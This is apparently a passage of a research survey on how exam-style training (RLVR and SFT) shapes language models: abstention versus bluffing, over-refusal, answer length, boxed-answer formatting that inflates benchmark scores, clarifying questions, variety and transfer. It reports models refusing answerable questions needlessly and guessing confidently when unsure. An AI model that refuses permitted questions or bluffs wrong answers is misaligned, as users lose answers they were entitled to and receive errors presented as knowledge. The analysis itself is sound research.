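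Damani and colleagues found that ordinary RLVR made calibration worse. RLCR, their method with a different reward, improved calibration without reducing accuracy, including on kinds of questions the model hadn't trained on. As with the hallucination tax, changing the reward changed the model's behavior. RLCR doesn't teach a model to abstain, however. The model always answers, and someone still has to decide how confident it must be before a user sees the answer.

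### The price of teaching a model to abstain

A model that refuses every question never hallucinates, so any gain in abstention has to be weighed against the good answers lost. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) measured both. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on examples of good answers and refusals, then applied reinforcement learning on a set of questions, about 30% of which were unanswerable.

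On answerable questions, the model scored 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for "I don't know". On unanswerable ones, it scored 0.3 for refusing to answer and another 0.7 for correctly explaining what was missing, such as a definition of *y* in a question that asks for *x*² + *y*.

The table shows results on the team's own test. The share of wrong answers is what remains after subtracting right answers and refusals.

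| Model | Right | Wrong | Refused | Unanswerable: refused | Unanswerable: missing part explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 32.4% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 32.0% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2% | 22.4% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
| Abstain-R1 with no penalty for needless refusals | 46.1% | 17.7% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |

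The second row shows that exam-style training can reduce needless refusals as well as encourage bluffing. Refusals of unanswerable questions fell by half, another instance of the hallucination tax. But the original model had refused answerable questions twice as often as unanswerable ones, so its refusals were a poor guide to what it could do. Training without unanswerable questions almost eliminated the needless refusals and added a similar number of right answers, while the share of wrong answers hardly changed.

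Compared with that version, Abstain-R1 gives about 10 fewer right answers per 100 answerable questions and about 10 fewer wrong ones. If each right answer adds a point and each wrong answer subtracts one, the two versions score almost the same on these questions (35.5 and 34.8), and Abstain-R1 does far better on the unanswerable ones. A developer who looked only at accuracy would still pick the other version, which almost never responds that a question can't be answered.

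The last row shows that the model's behavior depends heavily on the details of the reward. Without a penalty for needless refusals, the model refused more than a third of the questions it should have tried to answer.

Thakur and colleagues tested Abstain-R1 and two Trust-Align models, which were also trained to abstain, on their Minecraft questions, this time with documents in the prompt. The smaller Trust-Align model correctly abstained on 89.3% of unanswerable questions, up from 35.7% before this training. But it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones, and its accuracy fell from 49.1% to 22.7%.

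Its refusals were also poorly targeted. On the answerable questions it declined, the original model's accuracy was 43.2%, not much below its overall average. Well-targeted refusals would mostly have been on questions the model was going to get wrong. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Trust-Align, because its developers trained it to answer only from the documents, while the Minecraft test also accepts answers from memory.

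Abstain-R1 did better, correctly abstaining on 87.7% of the unanswerable questions and attempting 73.1% of the answerable ones, but most of this came from its special prompt. With the same prompt, the original model reached 75.7% and 75.9%. Prompting alone also made a large difference in other studies. In Liang and colleagues' tests, five worked examples raised the original model's refusals of unanswerable questions from 9.4% to 59.2%, and in AbstentionBench, a system prompt that described when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models. Even small models can apparently abstain more than they do by default, although a prompt doesn't necessarily make them refuse the right questions.

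Some released assistants decline often even without such training by outsiders. *KGHaluBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of its factual questions, and describes this as over-abstention that limits their usefulness, but the rate alone doesn't prove that they decline too often. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to guess on SimpleQA, only about one in eleven of the added guesses was right, so most of those refusals had been sensible. *KGHaluBench* also recommends that models tell users where to find reliable information when they decline, which would make any refusal more useful.

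### Leading models on a test that penalizes errors

The AA-Omniscience benchmark, which subtracts a point for every wrong answer, shows most clearly how the newest models behave under a penalty. Its questions come from fields in which people increasingly use language models, such as law and health, rather than from trivia (*AA-Omniscience*, 2025).

Only four of 40 models scored above zero when the test appeared in November 2025, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13 on a scale from −100 to 100. Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6 Astra later reached 44 on the same version. The company has since removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first on this harder version, with 67. Scores on public and private questions were nearly identical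 across 86 models, so leaked questions are unlikely to explain the progress.

Much of the improvement came from greater knowledge rather than less guessing. Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly, so its score of 67 implies that it gets about 12% wrong and declines or only partly answers the other 9%. When it fails to give the right answer, it gives a wrong one more than half the time.

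Fable 5.1 shows how an increase in wrong answers can cancel out a gain in accuracy. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it was more accurate than Fable 5 (67.2% against 65.4%) but gave wrong answers to a larger share of the questions it didn't get right (72.6% against 63.6%). Per 100 questions, it gave about 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones, so its score stayed level. An accuracy leaderboard would have shown only the improvement. Claude Opus 5 also scored higher than its predecessor while answering more often when unsure, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*.

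The models guess this much even though the prompt discourages it. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reproduces a prompt from the test, according to which the model should be clear if it doesn't know, because that is better than a wrong answer. The prompt doesn't give the size of the penalty for a wrong answer. Most users add no such warning, so the test may understate how often these models guess in ordinary use.

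The size of the penalty also affects which model ranks highest. The two Gemini 4 models with the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%, score no higher than 64, so they answer at most about 65% of the questions correctly. With a penalty of 1, Fable 5.2's additional correct answers outweigh its additional errors. With a penalty of 9, which may be closer to the stakes of a question about a drug dose, Fable 5.2's current answers would score −29, less than a model that declined every question.

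## Changes in the form and manner of answers

Training can also change the length and layout of an answer and whether the model asks the user a question. Suppose someone types, "My sister lands at 6:10. When should I leave to pick her up?" An assistant that treats this as an exam question has to produce a time, so it assumes a 40-minute drive and half an hour for luggage, works through 6:10 + 0:30 − 0:40 in numbered steps, and ends with "6:00" in a box.

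A more useful reply might be that she will probably need half an hour to get out, so the user should aim to arrive at 6:40 and leave at 6:00 if the drive takes 40 minutes. The assistant could then ask how long the drive is. The arithmetic is the same, but a user who lives 15 minutes away and follows the first reply would leave 25 minutes too early. A grader whose answer key is "6:00" would accept the first reply and might reject the second because it doesn't end in a single time.

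### Length

Exam training can make answers too short when the benchmark expects a reply of a word or two, since explanation can only lower the score. It can also make them too long when the grader reads only the final answer, since the length of the explanation doesn't affect the score.

Some early assistants that respond to images gave answers that were too short. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) shows a user asking InstructBLIP whether a picture is unusual and requesting a detailed explanation, to which the model replied "yes". This is a single example, but the team gives a plausible explanation. InstructBLIP had trained on academic question sets with very short answers, and the prompts didn't indicate that a short answer was wanted. Its developers had also trained only a small component that connects the image to the language model, which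 may have been too limited to control reply length.

Liu and colleagues trained their own model, LLaVA-1.5, on short-answer questions that included an instruction to answer using a single word or phrase. The model could then associate short replies with the instruction instead of with questions in general. On MME, a test made of yes/no questions, adding one academic question set raised the score from 809.6 to 1,197.0, and adding the instruction raised it to 1,323.8. On MM-Vet, which tests more natural conversation about images, the score rose from 25.5 to 27.7 with the question set, then fell to 26.3 with the instruction. Training on the question set therefore did no measurable harm to conversation, even without the instruction. The training data also included conversations, which may have helped prevent such harm.

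Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) often makes answers longer, because checking a sum a second time carries no penalty and occasionally catches an error. *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports that QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, answered "what is the answer of 2 plus 3?" with 13 solutions in 901 tokens (words or pieces of words). The first solution was correct and took 39 tokens, and later ones converted the numbers to binary and Roman numerals.

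The same team found that this was an extreme case of a common pattern. On 2,305 elementary-school problems, DeepSeek-R1 used an average of 845 tokens and got 97.1% right, while Llama-3.3-70B, an ordinary assistant, used 166 and got 95.6% right. When the reasoning models reached a correct answer, their first solution was already correct more than 92% of the time.

Models also reason at length about simple questions outside mathematics. *OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,327 easy questions from 72 fields and 133 easy mathematics problems. In one question, the model must give the length in centimeters of a 1-meter steel rod. Switching on reasoning in Qwen3-8B added 1,588 tokens per question and raised accuracy from 95.9% to 98.1%. In Claude Sonnet 4, it added 706 tokens and raised accuracy from 97.4% to 99.3%.

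The gains were small partly because the team kept only general questions that another model had answered correctly eight times out of eight. The differences among reasoning models were more informative. OpenAI's o3 used 235 tokens and its open model GPT-OSS-120B used only 154, while Magistral Small used 3,303. Learning to solve hard questions evidently doesn't have to make a model reason at length on easy ones.

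The problem gets worse when a question lacks necessary information, such as the drive time to the airport. In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) removed one number from each of 582 grade-school problems and compared the length of the responses, including the reasoning.

| Model | Type | Tokens, complete question | Tokens, one number missing |
|---|---|---|---|
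| GPT-4o | Ordinary | 212 | 202 |
| Gemini 1.5 | Ordinary | 156 | 103 |
| o1 | Reasoning | 348 | 838 |
| o3-mini | Reasoning | 384 | 1,516 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 1,226 | 3,246 |

In 95.5% of its responses to the incomplete questions, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that the question might be unsolvable, on average by the second step of its reasoning. It then kept rereading the question and guessing what the user meant, and usually answered anyway. When the team asked it for the value of *a* with no other information, it generated thousands of tokens and answered 2.

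Fan and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) causes the habit of writing overly long answers because the reward does too little to limit length, and that other models then pick it up through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They tested only whether SFT spreads the habit. After they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to formulas with undefined variables, its answers to grade-school problems became much longer, whether or not a number was missing. Fine-tuning on very little data can therefore spread the habit. The evidence that RLVR causes it is weaker because it comes from comparing finished models from different developers.

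RLVR doesn't always lengthen answers. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025) reports that when a model was trained to find the longest increasing subsequence in a list of numbers, with a reward only for correct answers, its responses quickly became shorter. This fits the idea that training reinforces length when more steps help on the practice problems, as they usually do on hard competition problems. A model trained on those problems may then write out steps even for a question that needs none.

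### Boxes and solution templates

Mathematics graders often look for the final answer inside a box, which the model produces with a typesetting command. Training therefore rewards the model for boxing its answer as well as for getting it right.

*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) measured whether the habit of putting final answers in a box carries over to multiple-choice questions outside mathematics. The study compared small base models with versions that other teams had trained using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), with no supervised fine-tuning in between. Among responses that stated an answer, the share containing a box rose from 26.6% in the base models to 58.3% in the trained versions. On questions where neither model reached the length limit, it rose from 34.7% to 81.9%. Each question appeared once with a request for a box and once without, so part of the increase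 may come from the trained models following that request more often.

The change in format also inflated the scores. In one example, the base model and the trained model both chose option B, but a grader that counted only boxed answers marked only the trained model correct. Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, the average gain was 22.5 points with graders from public code, but 4.0 points when the same responses were scored by a grader that also counted answers in the text. Lyu attributes 82% of the reported gain to format. Some of these graders were not designed for these tests, so published gains may be less inflated.

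In a larger pair of models with 32 billion parameters, trained with a different recipe, almost none of the gain came from format. The base model used boxes when asked, and the trained model rarely used them when not asked. RLVR can therefore teach a model to use boxes everywhere, but it doesn't always do so.

A model that seems to box its answers spontaneously may be following a hidden instruction. *CoRE* (2026) gives Qwen2.5-Math models mathematics questions without a formatting instruction because they box their answers anyway, while other models often don't and then score near zero. But *CoRE* also uses each model's standard chat template, and Lyu notes that the default system message for Qwen2.5-Math-7B includes an instruction to box the answer.

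In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) measure most directly how answer formatting learned in training carries over to everyday requests. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on mathematics solutions with boxed answers, then asked it for other things, such as gift advice or technical instructions. The model boxed an answer in 10.3% of these replies. When every training solution began with a sentence saying that the model always boxes its final answer, the rate rose to 94.5%.

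This experiment used SFT, and the researchers wanted the habit to spread because it served as a simple model of rules that developers might want an assistant to follow everywhere. For exam training, the 10.3% figure is more relevant, and it suggests that the format stays mostly, but not entirely, within mathematics. Seemingly irrelevant details can also affect how far it spreads. A neutral opening sentence saying that the question was one of a larger set raised the rate to 62.5%, which the researchers can't explain. Real assistants also train on ordinary conversations, which probably discourages stray boxes.

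Solution templates can spread in a similar way. In the subsequence experiment, adding a reward for format led the model to include Python code in nearly all of its responses, up from 35.1% before training. The code made the solutions look more rigorous, but the model didn't work through it to find the answer and was about as accurate as the version trained without the format reward. Neither this experiment nor the two studies of boxes counted solution templates or stray option letters in replies to everyday requests.

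### Clarifying questions

Exam graders give no credit for clarifying questions, so exam training gives a model no practice in asking them, and assistants very rarely ask. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 575 ambiguous and 425 unambiguous questions. "Who played Annie?", for example, is ambiguous because the answer differs for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. Even the models that asked most often did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made them ask even less, although the passages couldn't show which film the user meant.

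When Su and Cardie asked the models to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most recognized 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. They conclude that models often notice ambiguity but don't act on it. The gap between noticing and acting is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because most models also called many clear questions ambiguous. The question-answering prompt also told the models to answer directly, which may have discouraged them from asking for clarification.

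Newer models don't necessarily ask more clarifying questions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) gave models instructions to place a piece, using descriptions that could fit more than one. GPT-5.5 and GPT-4.1 asked so few questions that it was unclear whether they asked them at the right moments.

Preference training, as well as exam scoring, may lead assistants to answer before finding out what the user wants. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) point out in *CollabLLM* that this training usually rewards one reply at a time, and a complete draft tends to look more helpful than a question, even if it rests on a wrong guess about what the user wants. In one example, a user asks for code that splits a text file into words. One reply provides code immediately but removes common words, which the user hadn't requested. Another first asks about the user's preferences. A judge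 of immediate helpfulness preferred the first reply, while a check for working code gave both replies zero.

The team's solution is to reward a reply for where the conversation leads. A second language model plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns. The reward for the reply is the average, over several such continuations, of

task success − penalty for length + rating for engagement.

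A model can now earn a high reward for asking a question if the user's answer leads to a better result. With two or three turns of lookahead, the reply that asked about the user's preferences scored much higher than the one that guessed them.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B this way on conversations about coding, then tested it on a different task, answering questions about a text. The table shows how often each model asked for clarification.

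| Model | Ambiguous questions | Clear questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B before training | 16.3% | 9.6% |
| CollabLLM | 52.8% | 27.7% |

The training more than tripled how often the model asked when it should, but also nearly tripled how often it asked needlessly. If failing to ask and asking needlessly are equally bad, CollabLLM does better than GPT-4o only when more than about 38% of questions are ambiguous. A needless question also takes up the user's time. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) therefore recommends asking only if the answer would change the result. In the airport example, the drive time determines when to leave, but the sister's airline probably doesn't matter.

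In a study with 201 participants who wrote documents with an AI assistant, CollabLLM, the model that asked questions, raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time spent by 10.4% compared with the original model. Prompting the original model to ask questions worked less well because it kept asking unnecessary ones.

Models can be trained to ask clarifying questions even when their answers are checked automatically. *SpeakRL* (2025) adds a reward for asking the right question at the right time to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and reports more successful tasks and shorter conversations. The obstacle is that ordinary exam training uses complete questions and allows only one reply, but developers can change both. Training a model to reason isn't a substitute for training it to clarify. Large reasoning models didn't consistently do better than ordinary assistants on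 *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025), which tests clarification over several turns.

### Variety

Rewarding a model for correct answers pushes it toward its most likely answer, which can make its output less varied. Less variety suits a question with one right answer, but a request for a story idea or a baby name has many good answers, and a user who asks twice probably wants something new.

The subsequence experiment gives direct evidence of this narrowing. When the researchers rewarded only the answer, the model's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads probability over possible next words, fell sharply. When they also rewarded format, entropy stayed higher and accuracy was similar. The loss of variety therefore came from the design of the reward and wasn't necessary for the score. But the researchers measured it on one mathematical task, where few users would miss the variety.

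*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) covers a much broader range of behavior. It measures how much probability language models gave to about 26 million responses by 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. Post-trained models almost always predicted these responses less well than their base models did. The average drop was 0.11 standard deviations for instruction tuning, 0.14 for reasoning training and 0.07 for training on images. These effects are small but growing. In the Qwen family, the effect of instruction tuning rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

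This study doesn't isolate the effect of exam-style training. Every kind of post-training it tested made models less human-like, though reasoning training had the largest effect, as one would expect if rewards for correct answers were partly responsible. Less varied output can't fully explain the change, because the models' most likely answers also matched people's choices less often than before, which greater consistency alone would not have caused.

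Being less human-like isn't always a defect, since a user who wants advice is better off without people's systematic errors in reasoning. The loss of human likeness matters more when someone wants to know how customers will react to an announcement or how a student might misunderstand a lesson. Training after pretraining doesn't have to cause this loss. Fine-tuning on human responses made the model Centaur better at predicting behavior in new experiments, by 0.28 standard deviations.

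Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, studied the lack of variety in models' answers more directly. They fine-tuned 12 open models to draw random numbers from specified probability distributions. The models then also gave more varied answers when asked for a random city, animal or food. The number of different first tokens that accounted for 90% of the probability grew by a factor of 10 to 100.

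In some models, this training reduced other abilities, especially arithmetic, so anyone choosing between versions by mathematics scores would pick the less varied one. The experiment shows that narrow output can be reversed, but not that exam training caused it, because the researchers didn't compare the models before and after such training. They argue that neither pretraining nor post-training encourages models to match the variety a request calls for.

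### Prose quality

The clearest public statement by a developer about a model's prose concerns GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that, according to OpenAI's data, the model did particularly well on a benchmark of professional tasks and on tests of coding and mathematical reasoning. Some users found its writing worse than that of GPT-4.5, a February 2025 model that OpenAI had promoted partly for its writing.

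OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to these complaints at a meeting with developers on January 26, 2026. Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality* quotes the question, which described the model's writing as "unwieldy" and "hard to read". Altman replied, "I think we just screwed that up." He said OpenAI had decided to put most of its effort into intelligence, reasoning, coding and engineering, and that because its capacity was limited, it sometimes neglected one thing while focusing on another. Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman admits GPT-5.2’s writing quality was “screwed up” by OpenAI* (2026) describes weeks of similar feedback from users.

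These complaints are anecdotes, but Altman's admission makes them more credible, since he had little reason to invent a fault in his company's product. However, he attributed the fault to neglect, and spending less time on prose could make the writing worse even if training on reasoning did it no harm. He also mentioned areas of work rather than benchmark scores, so his remarks don't show that OpenAI was pursuing exam results for their own sake.

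One open training run suggests that RLVR needn't make answers less appealing. The largest Tülu 3 model's win rate on open-ended requests rose slightly during RLVR, though the judge was a language model, whose ratings may not reflect everything that makes prose tiring to read. Altman also presented the problem as fixable, saying he hoped later versions of GPT-5 would write much better than GPT-4.5 and that even models built mainly for coding should write well.

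## Whether gains on exams transfer to other tasks

Training for an exam can also change how well a model does things the exam doesn't test. Suppose practice on contest mathematics raises a model's score on contest problems. If the model also gets better at planning, the transfer is positive. If its planning stays the same, the transfer is zero, and if its planning gets worse, the transfer is negative. According to Premise 3 of the case against benchmark optimization, behavior learned for exams carries over to ordinary use, but that behavior could help as well as harm.

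A fair test of transfer starts from one model, changes one part of its training, and compares the resulting models on tasks chosen in advance. If researchers choose the tasks afterward, they can report just the ones that happened to improve. Even a fair test can mislead if the original model scores badly only because its answers are in the wrong format. Learning the format will then look like an improvement in planning or science.

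### An audit of open reasoning models

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open reasoning models on three groups of tasks: mathematics, other reasoning such as science and programming, and tasks that need little reasoning, such as conversation. They compared each model with the one its developers had started from. For each group, they calculated

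gain = average of (score after − score before) / score before,

and then

Transferability Index = 100 × gain on the other group / gain in mathematics.

An index of 100 means that scores on the other tasks rose by the same proportion as mathematics scores. A negative index means that scores on the other tasks fell while mathematics scores rose.

The team lists the index for 15 models. On tasks that need little reasoning, the index was negative for all nine models trained with SFT, ranging from −3.1 to −166.3, and positive for five of the six trained with reinforcement learning. On other reasoning tasks, nearly all the models improved, regardless of training method.

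The audit doesn't compare SFT and reinforcement learning fairly, because seven of the nine SFT models started as finished assistants, while all six reinforcement learning models started as base models. An assistant can already follow instructions, so it has more of that ability to lose in training. General-Reasoner offers the most informative comparison because its SFT and reinforcement learning versions share a base model and a source of questions. Its index on tasks that need little reasoning was −56.6 after SFT and 38.9 after reinforcement learning.

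### The same questions with two training methods

Huan and colleagues then ran their own experiment with Qwen3-14B-Base and 47,000 mathematics problems. For SFT, they used solutions written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and kept only those with correct final answers. RLVR used only the problems and their correct answers. The table shows the scores in percent.

| Test | Before | After SFT | After RLVR |
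|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 37.0 | 38.0 |
| MATH-500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| OlympiadBench (contest mathematics) | 27.9 | 25.0 | 33.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (healthcare exams) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| CoQA (conversation about a text) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
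| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting made-up content) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

RLVR raised every score, although the model had trained only on mathematics. SFT raised the mathematics scores almost as much but sharply lowered scores on the last four tests.

The index for RLVR on those four tests can be calculated from the table. Relative to their original values, scores rose by 182% on CoQA, 9% on MC-TACO, 1% on IFEval and 14% on HaluEval, an average of 51.6%. The four mathematics scores rose by an average of 175.9%, so the index is 100 × 51.6 / 175.9 = 29.3. Nearly all of it comes from CoQA, where the original score was very low. Without CoQA, the index would be 4.6.

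Low starting scores cause a bigger problem in the other reasoning group. The original model scored 10.7% on ACPBench, less than guessing usually earns on a multiple-choice test, so it was probably failing to give answers the grader could read. Another team later tested the same model and got 54.3%. The scores in the table give RLVR an index of about 84 on other reasoning, which would fall to about 14 with 54.3% as the starting score. The table also gives SFT an index of about 86, but the paper prints 79.6 for RLVR and 68.6 for SFT, so RLVR's apparent advantage on this index is doubtful.

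The index also becomes extreme when the gain in mathematics is small. The team trained another SFT model on solutions that Qwen3-32B wrote without long reasoning. It averaged 29.0% on the last four tests, compared with 21.1% for the SFT model in the table. Yet its index was much lower, at −250.2 compared with −41.2, because it had improved much less in mathematics. The raw scores are a better guide than the index, and RLVR still does better on them.

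### Benefits beyond mathematics

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with much the same mathematics problems. It used Qwen3-14B-Base again and added Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model already trained as an assistant. The table shows selected scores before and after RLVR.

| Test | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
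| GPQA Diamond | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| Other science questions | 42.2 → 46.4 | 36.7 → 32.5 |
| Use of software tools | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| CoQA (conversation) | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
| HaluEval (made-up content) | 35.8 → 29.1 | 61.2 → 60.2 |
| WildGuardTest (safety refusals) | 74.0 → 66.3 | 77.1 → 75.9 |

Qwen did get better at planning. It gained almost 12 points on ACPBench from a plausible starting score, and when the team added 5,000 programming problems to the training data, the score reached 72.1%. Qwen also improved at science. In a separate run, its average on GPQA rose from 36.7% to 46.0%, with 1,024 attempts at each question so that luck had little effect on the average. These skills could help people who use an assistant for studying or technical work.

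After training on the same problems, Qwen improved on six of the 11 tests outside mathematics and programming, while Gemma improved on only two and got worse at planning and science. A developer can't assume that a benefit found in one model will appear in another.

The evidence on fact-checking is also inconsistent. HaluEval measures how well a model can tell accurate content from hallucinations, a useful skill for an assistant. Huan and colleagues found a 5-point improvement after RLVR, but Cheng and colleagues found a loss of almost 7 points in the same base model. The two runs differed in length and other settings, so the improvement may not be reliable.

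Better answer formatting can also account for much of the gain on broader sets of tests. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with RLVR, and its average on 12 general reasoning tasks rose from 33.8% to 43.8%. Three of those tasks account for about 8 of the 10 points, including MMLU-Pro, where the score rose from 9.2% to 45.7%. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so the original model did no better than guessing. Much of the gain on that test may come from learning to state an answer properly rather than from greater knowledge.

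### Obedience to instructions

People often tell an assistant how to answer a question. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models follow such instructions when solving math problems. Its benchmark, MathIF, has 420 problems, each with one to three added instructions that a program can check, such as to use no commas, write in lowercase or end with a particular phrase. Qwen3-14B, the best of the 23 reasoning models tested, followed all the instructions in only 50.7% of its replies.

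That result doesn't show that training made the models worse at following instructions, so the team also trained four base models on mathematics. Qwen2.5-7B followed all the instructions in 16.0% of its replies before training, 7.9% after SFT and 10.5% after RLVR. Its average mathematics score rose from 13.6% to 23.1% with SFT and 28.4% with RLVR. When the RLVR reward included a small bonus for marking the reasoning and the answer as separate parts, the model followed all the instructions in 14.5% of its replies, close to the original level.

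The other three models also became slightly less obedient after RLVR, but the differences were only two to eight replies out of 420, which could be chance. None of the four models had been through ordinary assistant training, so they were already rarely obedient before RLVR and had little room to become less so.

Long reasoning seems to be part of the problem. Fu and colleagues trained another model with different limits on the length of its replies. With a limit of about 1,000 tokens, it followed instructions more often than before training but became worse at mathematics. With a limit of about 8,000, it improved at mathematics but followed instructions less often. Qwen3-32B was evidently able to follow many of the instructions it had ignored, because its instruction-following score rose from 43.8% to 59.3% when the researchers repeated the instructions at the end of its reasoning, just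 before it answered. However, its share of correct answers fell from 70.0% to 63.8%.

Results on IFEval, which covers more ordinary requests, give less reason to blame RLVR. Huan and colleagues found a gain of 0.8 points, while Cheng and colleagues found losses of 6.6 points for Qwen and 1.2 for Gemma. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 62.4% to 59.8% after reinforcement learning on reasoning, and describes the model's instruction following as largely stable. The model became better at using tools over several turns, but it also hallucinated much more when using them, which a general test of instruction following would not have detected.

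SFT on mathematics did far more damage. Qwen3-14B-Base lost 27 points on IFEval in Huan and colleagues' experiment and 44 in Cheng and colleagues', and Gemma lost 45. Learning to reason doesn't have to cause such losses. *ImpRIF* (2026) trained models to reason about complicated instructions instead of mathematics, and both SFT and reinforcement learning made them follow such instructions better.

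### Coding models tuned for one benchmark

Programming offers a test of transfer between much more similar tasks. In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) studied seven public models that other teams had tuned to fix reported software problems, the task in SWE-bench Verified. The tuning had raised the models' scores on that benchmark by 13 to 33 points. Almost half of the benchmark's tasks come from one project, Django, so they made three new tests from Django's code. A model had to write a missing function from its description, finish a half-written one, or repair a broken one.

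If the tuning had taught general programming skill, the models should have improved on these closely related tasks. Scores fell in 18 of the study's 28 comparisons between a tuned model and its original, and rose in the other 10. These counts include results on LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems.

Transfer varied by task. Six of the seven models got slightly better at writing a function from its description, but six got worse at finishing functions and six at repairing them. Some losses came from models ignoring the requested format. SWE-agent-LM-7B fell from 52.9% to 5.9% on writing functions, and the team reports that it sometimes failed to follow instructions. Most of the other models followed the format. Each model had only one attempt per task, so changes of a few points mean little.

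Shibaev and colleagues also fine-tuned two models themselves, on each of the three Django tasks separately, which allows a cleaner comparison. Every fine-tuned model improved by 5 to 23 points on the task it was trained on. On the other tasks, scores fell in 13 cases and rose in 5. For example, training the 32-billion-parameter model to finish functions raised its score on that task from 60.2% to 74.7% but lowered its score on repairs from 47.4% to 24.5%.

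This is good evidence that narrow fine-tuning can harm related skills. It is weaker evidence about leading assistants, whose developers train them on many kinds of tasks at once. Still, a programmer choosing between two small models with similar benchmark scores could easily pick the one that is worse at the work they need.

### Narrow training data

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Benchmark Shadows* that training data built around benchmarks can raise scores without a matching gain in general ability, even if it contains no leaked questions. For instance, a model trained mostly on documents in standard layouts may do well on document tests but badly on other reasoning.

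To test the idea, the researchers trained three copies of a small language model from scratch. The first received varied data throughout. For the first half of training, the second received only a tenth of that data, repeated ten times. The third received the first-half data after a language model had rewritten it in simpler, more common words and converted programs into one programming language. All three received the same varied data in the second half.

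These changes only imitate what benchmark-focused data might do, and the team measured the models' weights, not their performance on tasks. The measure was the share of weight matrices (the tables of numbers that make up a model) with a property often found in well-trained models. The final share was 78.6% with varied data, 81.3% with repetition and 77.2% with rewriting. The difference between rewriting and varied data is about three of the 224 matrices. Changing the schedule for the size of the training steps, while keeping the data the same, lowered the share to 61.2%.

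The same statistic was a poor guide to performance in another of the paper's experiments. Removing repeated prompts from the training data of a model that handles images improved its average scores in four of five groups of tests, but slightly lowered the share of matrices with the supposedly healthy property.

Zou and colleagues also compared released models that answer questions about images. AndesVL-4B slightly outscored Qwen3-VL-4B on a test of reading documents, 96% to 95.3%, but scored 27.1% on a test of visual mathematics, where Qwen3-VL-4B scored 51.6%. The theory that benchmark-focused data narrows a model's abilities predicts this kind of uneven profile. But the models differ in many ways besides their data, as the team acknowledges. The theory is plausible, but these experiments don't establish it.

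### Why the training method matters

SFT and RLVR can change a model in different ways even when they use the same questions. SFT trains the model to imitate every word of someone else's solution, including phrasing and habits it would rarely show on its own. RLVR reinforces the model's own successful attempts, so it is less likely to change how the model writes about other subjects.

Huan and colleagues found differences of this kind in the models' output. In one example, a user asks for an email telling their boss that they are quitting. The RLVR model's reply differed from the words the original model would have chosen at only 14 points, compared with 158 for the SFT model. Many of those 158 were expressions such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", which belong to long mathematical reasoning.

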